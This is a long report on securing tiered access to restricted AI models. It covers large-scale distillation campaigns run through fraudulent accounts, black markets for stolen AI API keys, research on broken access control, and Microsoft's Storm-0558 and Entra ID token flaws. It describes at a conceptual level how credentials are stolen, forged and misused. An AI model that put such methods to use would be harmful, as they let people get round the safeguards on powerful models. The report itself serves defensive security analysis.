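A later campaign was also spread across many accounts. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a letter from Anthropic to US lawmakers about operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The operators allegedly used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, 2026. If all the accounts were active throughout, each averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a programmer could easily reach in ordinary work. A usage limit low enough to stop these accounts would also have stopped many real customers.

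Anthropic instead looked for what the accounts had in common, such as thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax had still made more than 13 million exchanges by the time Anthropic described the campaign publicly.

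The reported numbers have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a news report carried by WDEZ, a US radio station, Anthropic named seven Chinese labs, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba in a period that began in May. That period overlaps with the one in the letter, so the two Alibaba figures should not be added together.

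Anthropic can count exchanges directly, but it has to infer who was behind them, and it competes with the companies it accuses. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, covered the February accusations. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints about Chinese companies that month. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The article points out that none of these disclosures measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

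Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, startups and security research programs, the routes fraudsters had most often used to set up accounts. This matters for trusted access programs because impostors evidently do pose as security researchers to get in. Anthropic does not say which security programs it meant or whether the accounts had looser safeguards.

### The market for stolen access

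Criminals now routinely trade ordinary AI accounts. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, cites Google researchers who found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97%, which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the account.

Much of the supply comes from malware that copies saved credentials from infected computers. Okta, a company that sells login systems, studied one collection of such data released in August 2026, which came from 5,871 machines. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that the collection contained 24 working API keys for AI services, or about one for every 245 machines. It also held 1,843 unexpired tokens, which a service issues after login so that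 the user doesn't have to log in again. Anyone who has a copy of a token can often use the account without a password or second factor. Not all of these tokens were for AI. Chavanne (2026), in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert*, notes that those from Google, Microsoft and Amazon came from general login systems. Attackers have also forged tokens, as they did against Microsoft in 2023.

Other sellers open fake accounts to collect free trial credit and route their customers' requests through those accounts. Okta could see almost 900 active users at one such service because the service had misconfigured one of its interfaces.

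The security company Bitsight found that an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums runs on stolen API keys (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*).

There appears to be no public report of anyone stealing or reselling an account approved for OpenAI's Daybreak or Anthropic's verification programs. This is weak reassurance, because the programs are new and have far fewer members than the public services, and a buyer of such an account would have every reason to keep quiet. Malware copies whatever credentials it finds, so an approved analyst with an infected laptop could lose a restricted key just as other users lose ordinary ones.

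### Which remedies would have helped

The developers of restricted models already require several protections against stolen credentials. Most of these protections would have helped somewhat against Storm-2139 or the xAI leaks, but would have done almost nothing to stop the fraudulent accounts.

| Remedy | Stolen Azure keys | Leaked xAI keys | Fraudulent Claude accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Login with a physical security key** | No | No | Hardly |
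| **Keys that expire after seven days** | Partly | Yes | No |
| **Limits by project or model** | Only for customers who didn't need images | Yes | No |
| **Requests only from approved network addresses** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Detection of unusual use** | Yes, after some harm | Unknown | Yes, across accounts |

OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to log in with a physical security key. Software that uses an API key bypasses the login page, so this rule would not have stopped anyone who found xAI's API key on GitHub from using it. A security key also doesn't protect a token that malware copies after login. That requires tying the token to the device, which Google's Chrome browser now supports. An impostor with a fraudulent account can buy a security key and use it for several accounts.

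Automatic expiry disables a leaked key even if everyone ignores the warnings. If xAI's keys had lasted seven days, the first would have stopped working within a week of its publication instead of lasting more than eight weeks. Storm-2139 would have had to keep finding new keys, which would have been harder except where customers' software kept publishing each replacement. Expiry doesn't stop a fraudulent customer, because the service issues the replacement key to the same impostor.

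Restricting a key to approved network addresses comes closest to making it useless to a stranger if it leaks. In Microsoft's account, the group sent its requests through its own servers, so a key that worked only from the customer's addresses should have failed. xAI could have limited its internal models to its own network in the same way, though this would have somewhat inconvenienced staff who worked elsewhere. The protection fails if the thief controls a computer inside the customer's network, because the requests then come from an approved address.

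A developer's main defenses against impostors are vetting and detection. Distillation was detectable because it takes an enormous number of answers. Someone who has tricked their way into a cyber tier may need only one working exploit, and could ask for it in a few requests that look like a penetration tester's ordinary work, so counting requests won't find them.

Revocation, however, should be more effective in a vetted program than it was in these cases. Storm-2139 could lose a key and keep operating because it had others, and a reseller can replace a banned account with another free trial. An impostor removed from a vetted program would need a registered company, background checks and two weeks of review to get back in. But the developer first has to find out which account to revoke.

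## What research finds about broken access control and excess permissions

With stolen keys and fraudulent accounts, the authorization layer could look up the right entitlement for the wrong person. It can also err by letting an account do something nobody meant to allow. No AI developer appears to publish how often this happens in its services, but researchers have measured it in ordinary software and studied why the people who manage permissions get them wrong.

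Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, define the problem precisely. Let *Q* be all the requests an application could receive. The intended policy *P* allows or denies each request, and so does the application's code, whose decisions they write as *P*<sub>impl</sub>. Access control is broken if the code allows at least one request that the policy denies:

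{*q* ∈ *Q* : *P*(*q*) = deny and *P*<sub>impl</sub>(*q*) = allow} ≠ ∅

If the hospital's billing clerk can use the cyber tier, the code is allowing a request that the policy denies. The opposite error, denying a request that the policy allows, would lock out the analyst.

Testers can observe what code does, but the intended access policy is harder to establish because developers rarely write it down. Liu and colleagues note that the source code is often the policy's only real specification. Anyone counting access control errors therefore has to infer what the owner wanted, which is one reason the available figures are rough.

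### Web applications

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, ranked broken access control as the most serious risk to web applications in 2021 and again in 2025. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) uses test results donated by security companies such as Veracode and Bugcrowd, covering more than 2.8 million applications. On average, 3.73% of the tested applications had one or more of the 40 weaknesses that OWASP classes as broken access control.

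The 3.73% figure is probably an average across the separate weaknesses, not the share of applications with any kind of broken access control. *A01:2021*, the corresponding page of the previous edition, gives an average of 3.81% and a maximum of 55.97%. The average could hardly be so low if it counted every application with at least one weakness, unless contributors had tested very few applications for the most common one. The share with some form of broken access control is therefore probably higher than 3.73%, by an unknown amount.

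Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* quotes a much larger figure from OWASP, that 100% of the tested applications had broken access control. In 2021, OWASP wrote that contributors had tested 94% of applications *for* broken access control, so the newer line may just be missing the word "for".

OWASP ranks weaknesses by how easily attackers can exploit them and how much damage they do, as well as by how common they are. Cryptographic failures therefore rank fourth, even though they averaged 3.80%, slightly more than broken access control. OWASP acknowledges that its data mostly reflect what automated tools can test. The data probably undercount authorization errors, because a tool can't determine whether a billing clerk is supposed to see a particular file.

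MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a public catalog of software weaknesses, ranks them using reports of actual flaws. Five entries in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) directly concern access control. The last column counts flaws from a catalog of those known to have been exploited.

| Weakness | Rank in 2024 | Rank in 2025 | Known exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing authorization** | 9 | 4 | 0 |
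| **Incorrect authorization** | 18 | 17 | 4 |
| **Improper access control** | Not ranked | 19 | 1 |
| **Missing authentication for a critical function** | 25 | 21 | 11 |
| **Authorization bypass through a user-controlled key** | 30 | 24 | 0 |

"Missing authorization" means the software doesn't check whether the user is allowed to do something, and "incorrect authorization" means it does the check incorrectly. In the last entry, the "key" is an identifier such as a record number. If the analyst can open the clinic's test results by supplying the clinic's record number, the software has this weakness, and the result is horizontal escalation.

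MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes a sample of 39,080 public records of vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and June 2025. MITRE scores each weakness by rescaling its frequency and average severity to run from 0 to 1, multiplying the two together and then multiplying by 100. The sample includes only flaws that somebody found and published, so the ranking doesn't show what share of software has a missing authorization check. It may also miss flaws in AI developers' authorization layers, because developers run these on their own servers and a company that fixes an error on its own servers may never publish a record of it.

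Missing authorization's rise from ninth to fourth also calls for some caution, because MITRE changed its counting method in 2025. Previously, it converted every entry to a simplified list of 130 weaknesses before counting. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that "improper privilege management" fell from 15th to 29th, with 219 records under the new method. It would have had 633 if MITRE had still counted the narrower weaknesses beneath it. MITRE's announcements in September and October 2026 were about a new version of the catalog, not a new ranking.

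At least one AI developer has briefly exposed a model in a similar way. On a Friday in early November 2024, people found that altering a web address let them use what seemed to be the full version of OpenAI's o1, which was then available only as a preview. OpenAI ended the access after about two hours. It told Tangermann, in *OpenAI Accidentally Leaked Its Upcoming o1 Model*, that it had been "preparing limited external access to the OpenAI o1 model and ran into an issue". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s o1 model leaked on Friday and it is wild* notes that OpenAI did not confirm which version people had used.

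OpenAI has not published the cause, but it looks like missing or incorrect authorization, since ordinary users reached a model they weren't supposed to have. It happened while OpenAI was opening the model to a small group, as every trusted access program does when it adds a model or a tier. The harm was small because o1, unlike a restricted model, was due for release to paying users anyway.

### Permissions that nobody needs

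An authorization layer can enforce its rules correctly and still allow too much if the rules are too generous. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, measured this in 789 open-source applications written for Amazon's cloud. The applications are made of serverless functions, small programs that the cloud provider runs on demand, and each function needs permission for whatever it does. The researchers' software reads a function's code, finds its calls to cloud services, looks up the minimum permission each call requires, and compares the result with what the developer granted.

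Of the applications studied, 376, or 47.7%, had permissions they didn't need. The median application held nine permissions, while the median number needed was one. One application for managing a task list had five functions. Its developer gave all five the same six permissions, although each used only one, so the function that displayed the tasks could also delete them. In 88.6% of the applications, every function shared a single set of permissions.

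The averages are far higher than the medians because of wildcards, symbols that stand for every action a service offers. The 184 applications that used wildcards to grant permissions had an average of about 2,878 permissions each, compared with about 15 for the rest. Seven applications gave their functions unrestricted access to everything in the owner's cloud account. Twelve had permissions that would help an intruder avoid detection, for instance by disabling logs, and none needed them.

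These are open-source projects that use one programming framework, so they may not represent what companies run. The software can also miss calls that pass through third-party code and so count a necessary permission as excess. When Yeboah-Duako and Datta removed the supposedly unnecessary permissions from a few applications and ran them, one function broke as a result. That suggests the method is fairly accurate, although the trial was small.

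Vendors report much more dramatic figures. Microsoft, which has sold software for managing cloud permissions, has published several:

- Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90% of identities (the accounts of people and programs) used less than 5% of the permissions they held. The data came from risk assessments at over 150 organizations.
- Redmondmag's *Microsoft Suggests Tracking Cloud Permissions in 2023 Report* (2023) cites a finding from more than 500 assessments that only 1% of permissions were in active use.
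- Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) counted 209 million identities with 51,000 permissions, and found that they used 2% of the permissions.

The 51,000 figure probably refers to kinds of permission. It can't be the number of individual grants, because there would then be one for about every 4,100 identities, and nearly all identities could do nothing. If it does refer to kinds, the identities together used about 1,000 of them, but we can infer little from that about how much any one account could do.

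All these figures count unused permissions, some of which may still be necessary. The hospital's incident responders might go months without using the cyber tier and then need it during a break-in. Yeboah-Duako and Datta avoid most of this problem because they look at what the code could ever do, not at what it did last month. Their result is therefore the better guide, and it still shows a serious problem.

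### Why administrators grant too much

For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 people at five organizations who managed access to buildings or computer files. The people who decided who should have access usually didn't change the settings themselves. They couldn't see the settings without asking, and the people who made the changes often didn't know what the decision-makers wanted.

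Six of the 13 described personnel changes, including departures, that nobody had told them about. One disabled former employees' accounts as soon as he heard they had left, then got complaints from staff who wanted the replacements to keep using the same accounts. Another sent out a monthly list of who had access to what, but two administrators who received regular lists reviewed them only once or twice a year, and occasionally found someone who shouldn't have had access.

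The records went out of date. One department kept a card for each person listing the keys they held, but did not update the cards when it changed a lock, so a card could show access to a room that the person's key no longer opened. Administrators also disliked exceptions, partly because they forgot making them.

Bauer and colleagues describe an employee of the French bank Société Générale who moved from monitoring trades to making them. The bank did not remove the employee's earlier access rights, and in 2008 it reported a loss of $7.2 billion from the employee's trades.

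The interviews are old, most were about access to doors, and none took place at a for-profit company or a very large organization. They can't show how common each problem is. But the problems come from how people divide up work, so newer software doesn't remove them by itself. A hospital divides work the same way if its head of security chooses the analysts and its IT department edits the groups.

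Administrators also grant too much access when they try to fix mistaken denials. Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017), in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, studied how administrators respond when a legitimate user gets an "access denied" message. Many use trial and error, loosening one setting after another until the message disappears. Xu and colleagues blame this partly on the messages, which often don't explain which rule caused the denial.

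According to Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Multiview*, the 2017 study found that 38.1% of attempts to fix an access denial introduced a security misconfiguration. That is a high rate for a routine task, and nobody has much reason to check the settings again once the complaint is closed. Public advice can make matters worse. Shen and colleagues found a forum question about a web server where the most popular answer was to turn off access control completely.

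Better information helps a great deal. Shen and colleagues built a tool that copies the system, switches its access rules off and on to find the ones responsible for a denial, and proposes several repairs that each grant as little as possible. It also lists what else each repair would allow. They gave five real problems to 20 people, 11 professionals and nine graduate students. With the tool, the share of insecure repairs fell from 44.0% to 2.0%, and diagnosis took 62% less time. The trial was small and the tool's own designers ran it, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

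The tool still leaves the choice of repair to the administrator, because only someone who knows the organization can tell which one fits. This choice is harder in a trusted access program than on a file server, because a safeguard working as intended can also refuse a request. An administrator who can't tell why a request failed, and is under pressure from an impatient analyst, may turn the tier on for the whole department.

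AI can now repair some broken access control in code. Liu and colleagues tested models on 46 real flaws from six web applications, counting a repair only if it blocked the attack without blocking legitimate requests. Eight models given one attempt each repaired 37.68% of the flaws on average, while the best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, repaired 78.99%. One patch also happened to fix a second flaw that had gone unnoticed for more than three years. Newer models would probably do better. However, the models started with a description of each flaw, and somebody still has to find the flaw and install the repair. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's report in May 2026 that maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 serious vulnerabilities that Project Glasswing had disclosed to them.

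### What a proof can settle

A developer might try to prove that there are no errors instead of looking for them one at a time. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves a limit on how general such a method can be. It starts from Lampson's access matrix and adds commands that change it. Each command checks whether certain permissions are present in certain cells. If they are, it adds or removes permissions, or creates or deletes a user or a resource. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman then ask whether any sequence of commands could put a given permission into a cell that didn't have it, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara in mathematical form.

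They proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every system of this kind, whether a permission can leak. The proof shows how to write commands that imitate any computer program. The matrix serves as the program's memory, and each command carries out one step. The commands leak a particular permission if and only if the program stops. A procedure that could always predict leaks could therefore always predict whether a program will stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

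The theorem's proof depends on a matrix that can grow without limit. If the numbers of users and resources are fixed, there are only finitely many possible matrices, and a computer could in principle check the system by examining them all. Ten accounts and three tiers make 30 cells. If each cell holds a yes or a no, there are 2<sup>30</sup> possible matrices, or about a billion, which a computer can handle. With 100 accounts there are 2<sup>300</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking all but the smallest services therefore requires a method that doesn't examine every matrix.

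The practical answer is to restrict how people write policies so that software can reason about all the cases at once. Amazon's Zelkova translates a cloud access policy into a logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that looks for values that would make the formula true. In the hospital example, the solver could check whether the policy would allow any request from the clinic's project for the hospital's test results. It either finds such a request or proves that none exists. Amazon later designed a policy language, Cedar, to support this kind of analysis. Cedar has no loops, so its policies can't imitate arbitrary programs. Its developers also proved that it denies any request that no rule permits.

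A check like this covers only the current policy. It won't show what an administrator might change later unless someone also analyzes who may edit the policy. But a service can run the check automatically before each change takes effect and reject any change that would break a stated rule.

The code that enforces the policy needs its own proof, which used to take a prohibitive amount of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. This revives Anderson's hope for a reference monitor that people can analyze completely, because it may now be feasible to verify software too large to verify by hand. The proofs cover specific properties, such as whether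 a program can crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. A proof that a program never crashes would not show that it denies access to users who lack permission.

A proof generally shows that a policy or piece of code meets its specification, but it doesn't cover many of the errors that administrators make.

| Error | Would a proof catch it? |
|---|---|
| **A rule for the clinic's project also covers the hospital's** | Yes, if the specification keeps the projects separate |
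| **The code ignores a rule in some cases** | Yes, if the proof covers the code |
| **A former analyst is still in the approved group** | No |
| **A test server reaches the model without consulting the policy** | Only if somebody included the server |
| **The developer approved an impostor** | No |
| **The specification allows something its writer didn't intend** | No |

The same limits apply to complete mediation. A developer can prove that every route it has listed goes through the authorization check, but the proof doesn't cover routes the developer missed. Proofs also can't replace classifiers, which are needed to assess what a request means.

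### How far the figures apply to AI developers

OWASP's 3.73% is an average over millions of applications, many of which presumably had small budgets and little expert attention, so it should not be used to estimate the chance that Anthropic's or OpenAI's authorization layer has a flaw. The leading AI developers employ security specialists and can have their own models search the code for errors. But they also change their products constantly, and each change to the rules can introduce a new error. In less than four months, Daybreak added several models and changed which safeguards applied to a Blue user.

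Experienced companies with large budgets make these mistakes too. Liu and colleagues note that Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €251 million in December 2024 over an access-control design defect that exposed the profiles of 29 million users. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that three years earlier, Amazon accidentally gave its support staff's standard role permission to read the contents of customers' stored files, instead of only descriptive information. Customers who checked only their own settings would have seen nothing wrong, because those settings had not changed. They depended on Amazon's definition of the support role, as Daybreak customers depend on OpenAI's definition of Blue.

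The research on administrators applies more directly, because both companies leave much of the work to the customer. The person who adds an analyst to a Daybreak group is an ordinary administrator, perhaps the same one who manages the hospital's file server, and faces the same missing notices and time pressure. Approval under Anthropic's Team plan covers every user, whether or not they need access, which is the pattern Yeboah-Duako and Datta found in most applications.

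Two features of the programs should make errors rarer than in the studies. Anthropic caps the number of users in its upper tiers, and a manager can read a list of 25 names in a minute. OpenAI's most restricted model requires several separate permissions, so a single careless change is less likely to open it to the wrong person. But all of those permissions could still be wrong for the same reason. If nobody tells the IT department that the analyst has left, the group membership, project key and login may all keep working.

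## Privilege escalation in Microsoft's identity systems, 2023 and 2025

Several permissions can also fail together if they rely on the same outside service to verify users' identities. Many organizations use Microsoft for this. In 2023, spies forged Microsoft login tokens and read email at 22 organizations. In 2025, a researcher found a flaw that could have made an outsider an administrator at almost any organization that logs in through Microsoft. Neither case of privilege escalation involved restricted AI capabilities, and Microsoft has fixed the flaws, but AI services rely on the same kind of login system.

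### Why services trust a signed token

When the hospital analyst logs in, an identity provider checks the password or security key and issues a token, a short digital record of who the analyst is, which organization they belong to and when the token expires. The provider signs the token with a secret number called a signing key. The signature depends on the token's contents, so it no longer matches if anyone alters them. Other services check the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them.

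The hospital's email, its patient records and an AI developer's service can therefore all accept the same login without receiving the analyst's password. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, calls this federation, in which one provider confirms users' identities to many services that other organizations run.

A valid signature proves only that someone used the signing key, so services can't tell tokens signed with a stolen key from real ones by their signatures. A service must also check that the key is allowed to sign tokens for that type of account and that the token belongs to the right organization. The 2023 intrusion involved a stolen key and a failure to check which type of account it could sign for. The 2025 flaw was a failure to check the token's organization.

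### Storm-0558

The spies belonged to a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which is separate from Storm-2139, the network that resold stolen Azure keys. The fullest account of what the spies did is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, describes Storm-0558 as affiliated with the Chinese government.

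Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organizations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

It signed its tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 because the process had been linked to a major outage. It had automated replacement for business accounts but not yet for consumer ones, and staff received no alerts about the age of active keys.

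A consumer key should have given access only to consumer accounts. But Microsoft had begun publishing the valid keys for consumer and organizational accounts in one place, at customers' request, without adequately updating the software that distinguished between the keys. Its email service for organizations therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. Together, the two errors exposed essentially any account on the service, anywhere in the world.

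The State Department noticed first. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. It depended on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium license. On June 16, 2023, the alert went off several times. It had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

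Microsoft first suspected more common causes, such as stolen passwords or infected devices. In late June it realized that somebody else was signing tokens with its key. Revoking the key then helped the investigation. Microsoft's own systems no longer used it, so any further attempt to sign with it had to come from the intruders.

Most other victims could not have found the intrusion this way. Few if any had the premium license, and Microsoft could turn on the detailed log for them only going forward. The Commerce Department first heard that the group had taken its data on June 21, but records that Microsoft supplied later put the first access on June 6. British investigators, following Microsoft's early advice, spent two days collecting victims' devices to test a theory that turned out to be wrong.

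Nobody has publicly established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from a dishonest insider to a quantum computer that could break encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Microsoft soon realized it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys too.

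The Board considers a theft by unknown means far more serious than an explained one, because the company can't be sure it has closed the way in. Microsoft has since made theft harder in general by moving its signing keys into specialized hardware and replacing them automatically, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). But it still described these measures as a defense against routes that "we suspect the actor used".

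### The Entra ID flaw

Entra ID is Microsoft's identity service for organizations. Each customer has a separate area, called a tenant, where its administrators decide who may do what. In July 2025, while Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema was preparing conference talks, Entra ID accepted a test request that it should have refused. Mollema explained in *One Token to rule them all* (2025) that the flaw could have given an attacker control of every tenant in the world, except probably those in separate national clouds.

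Microsoft's own services used an undocumented type of token to act on behalf of users. An older interface to Entra ID accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. Someone with their own tenant could therefore have acted as the hospital's administrator, which combines horizontal and vertical escalation. They could then have created accounts, granted permissions and reached the hospital's email, files and cloud servers. Stricter login rules at the hospital would not have prevented this, because the tokens bypassed them.

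Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, and Microsoft had repaired it worldwide by July 17. Microsoft added further restrictions on August 6 and published an advisory on September 4. Mollema published his account on September 17. A day later, Microsoft raised the severity score to 10.0, the maximum, because it had reclassified attack complexity from high to low. Customers did not have to do anything.

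Microsoft's advisory, *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), says without qualification that nobody had exploited the flaw. Mollema writes more cautiously that Microsoft's internal records showed no abuse. The difference matters because Microsoft did not log when it issued these tokens, and the older interface did not log what anyone read through it. An intruder who changed something would usually have left a record, but under the name of the administrator they were impersonating. Those records contained a telltale inconsistency, and Mollema published a search that customers could run to find it. Customers could not tell from their own logs whether somebody had read data without changing anything.

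Mollema probably found the flaw before any attacker did, since Microsoft can presumably see more than its customers can and no victim has come forward. But neither the advisory nor Mollema explains what Microsoft's records covered.

Practical 365's *Death by Token*, a commentary for administrators, objects that the flaw went undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative, the security program Microsoft launched in November 2023. By April 2025, Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months into the program, and one standard toolkit was checking 90% of the Entra ID tokens used by its own apps. Standardizing these checks was a sensible repair after Storm-0558, but complete mediation also requires sound checks on the remaining 10%.

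Tom Gallagher, a vice president at Microsoft's security response center, says in BeyondMachines' *Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability re-scored* that the company sped up work already underway to retire the old technology. This partly defends the program's priorities, but it also means that a component Microsoft wanted to remove could still have exposed nearly all its business customers.

### Old parts and missing records

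| | Storm-0558, 2023 | Entra ID flaw, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Old component** | A signing key from 2016 | An older interface and an internal type of token |
| **Check that failed** | Whether the key could vouch for business accounts | Whether the token came from the right tenant |
| **Possible reach** | Essentially any account on Microsoft's hosted email | Almost any Entra ID tenant |
| **Known abuse** | 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts | None |
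| **Who found it** | A customer | An outside researcher |
| **Time from report to repair** | Eight days to invalidate the key | Three days |
| **What the logs could not show** | How the key was stolen, and most victims' earlier mailbox activity | When Microsoft issued the tokens, and what anyone read with them |

Outsiders noticed both problems before Microsoft did. In 2023, the State Department had the right license and staff with three years of experience in spotting odd mailbox access. In 2025, Mollema happened to try an unlikely test. If either had been less thorough, the failure they found might have lasted much longer.

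In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) disclosed another Entra ID vulnerability with a severity score of 10.0, which one of its own employees had discovered. The advisory first listed the flaw as exploited, but Microsoft corrected this to "No" the next day. In November, Okunytė (2026) reported in *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* that an Entra breach had exposed information about customers' tenants and administrators' emails.

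Old components survive partly because removing them can break things. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys after an outage. An aging key is easier to overlook than an outage because it causes no visible trouble until somebody misuses it. The Board therefore recommends that cloud companies replace keys automatically and often, for example every month. That schedule would have made the 2016 key useless years before the intrusion, however the thieves got it. The Board also suggests separate keys for each customer, so that one theft exposes only one organization.

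Better logs would have shown who was affected by the two failures, though they would not have prevented either. The Board heard that the logs went back only 30 days, so the 2023 intrusion might have begun before mid-May. It wants providers to keep records of access to signing keys while a key is in use and for at least two years afterward. It also wants them to give customers logs of access to their data at no extra charge, and to keep those logs for at least six months. Microsoft has adopted a two-year minimum for its own security logs, though in April 2025 its engineering teams were still putting it into practice.

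Other companies were already doing some of what the Board recommends. Google, for instance, records many of the credentials it issues in a database, so it can check whether it issued a credential presented to it. A forged token fails this check even if its signature is valid. The Board notes that the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's identity provider. An AI developer that accepts such a provider's logins is one of these services.

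### What a tiered AI service inherits

Storm-0558 used its key only on email, as far as Microsoft could determine. Most importantly for tiered access, the Board found that the key could also have given it access to other applications that trusted Microsoft's identity provider, including some run by other companies.

Suppose the hospital's analysts reach the developer's cyber tier through single sign-on, and an intruder can forge the identity provider's tokens. The developer receives a correctly signed statement that the sender is an approved analyst. The authorization layer looks up the analyst, finds an entitlement and grants the request, and the log records the analyst's name. The analyst's physical security key doesn't prevent this, because the intruder never has to log in.

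If the hospital assigns the tier through groups kept by its identity provider, an intruder with administrator rights could also add an account to the right group, and the entitlement would then look legitimate. Revocation might be slow too. The tokens in the 2025 case lasted 24 hours, and nobody could cancel them early. A single failure could undermine the developer's assumptions about who is sending a request, what that person may do, whether anyone will notice misuse and how fast access can end.

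Adding more controls of the same kind hardly reduces this risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has three controls, and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. Now suppose that all three also fail whenever the identity provider does, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000. The chance that all three fail becomes

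0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000.

The shared dependency has made total failure about a thousand times more likely. Adding a fourth control that relies on the same provider leaves the chance of total failure almost unchanged, while adding one that doesn't rely on that provider, with the same 1 in 100 chance of failing, lowers it to about 1 in 100,000.

The developer's classifiers are independent in this sense because they assess every request, whoever sends it, although they are looser for an approved analyst. A security key that the analyst registers directly with the developer is also independent, if the developer asks for it in addition to the hospital's login. This adds a step for the analyst, which seems acceptable for a tier with 25 users.

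Other controls depend indirectly on the provider. A limit on network addresses might fail if the hospital's servers are in a cloud account that the same provider protects, because an intruder who has become an administrator could send requests from those servers. The developer's API keys don't depend on the provider's tokens, but an intruder who can log in as the hospital's administrator could create a new key.

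Microsoft fixed the 2025 flaw for all its customers within three days, while a hospital that ran its own login server would have had to learn of a flaw and install the fix itself. Most organizations would probably be worse at this than Microsoft, so these failures don't mean that developers should avoid large identity providers. There is no public evidence that anyone has entered a trusted access program with a forged token.

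The dependence is growing, however. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes using Entra identities to control what companies' AI agents may do. If the hospital's analyst and testing agent both have identities from the same provider, one failure at that provider could let an intruder impersonate both.

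## The US government's role in choosing who gets access in 2026

Login systems and entitlements only enforce decisions about who should have access. Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made those decisions for their own models. Over the summer, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off one group of users, approved some of the organizations that could use new models, and completed but did not publish a framework for choosing others. Reports conflict on how much of this the companies could have refused.

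### A voluntary order and a compulsory one

On June 2 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". These are models whose cyber skills pass a threshold chosen by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to select those partners. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing.

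A draft from May allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press, and some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. The 30 days in the order come before the release to partners, so officials would see a model even before the defenders in a program like Project Glasswing. Press reports have described the 30 days as a review before public release.

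Ten days later, the government used compulsory powers instead. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those among its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers to ensure compliance. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

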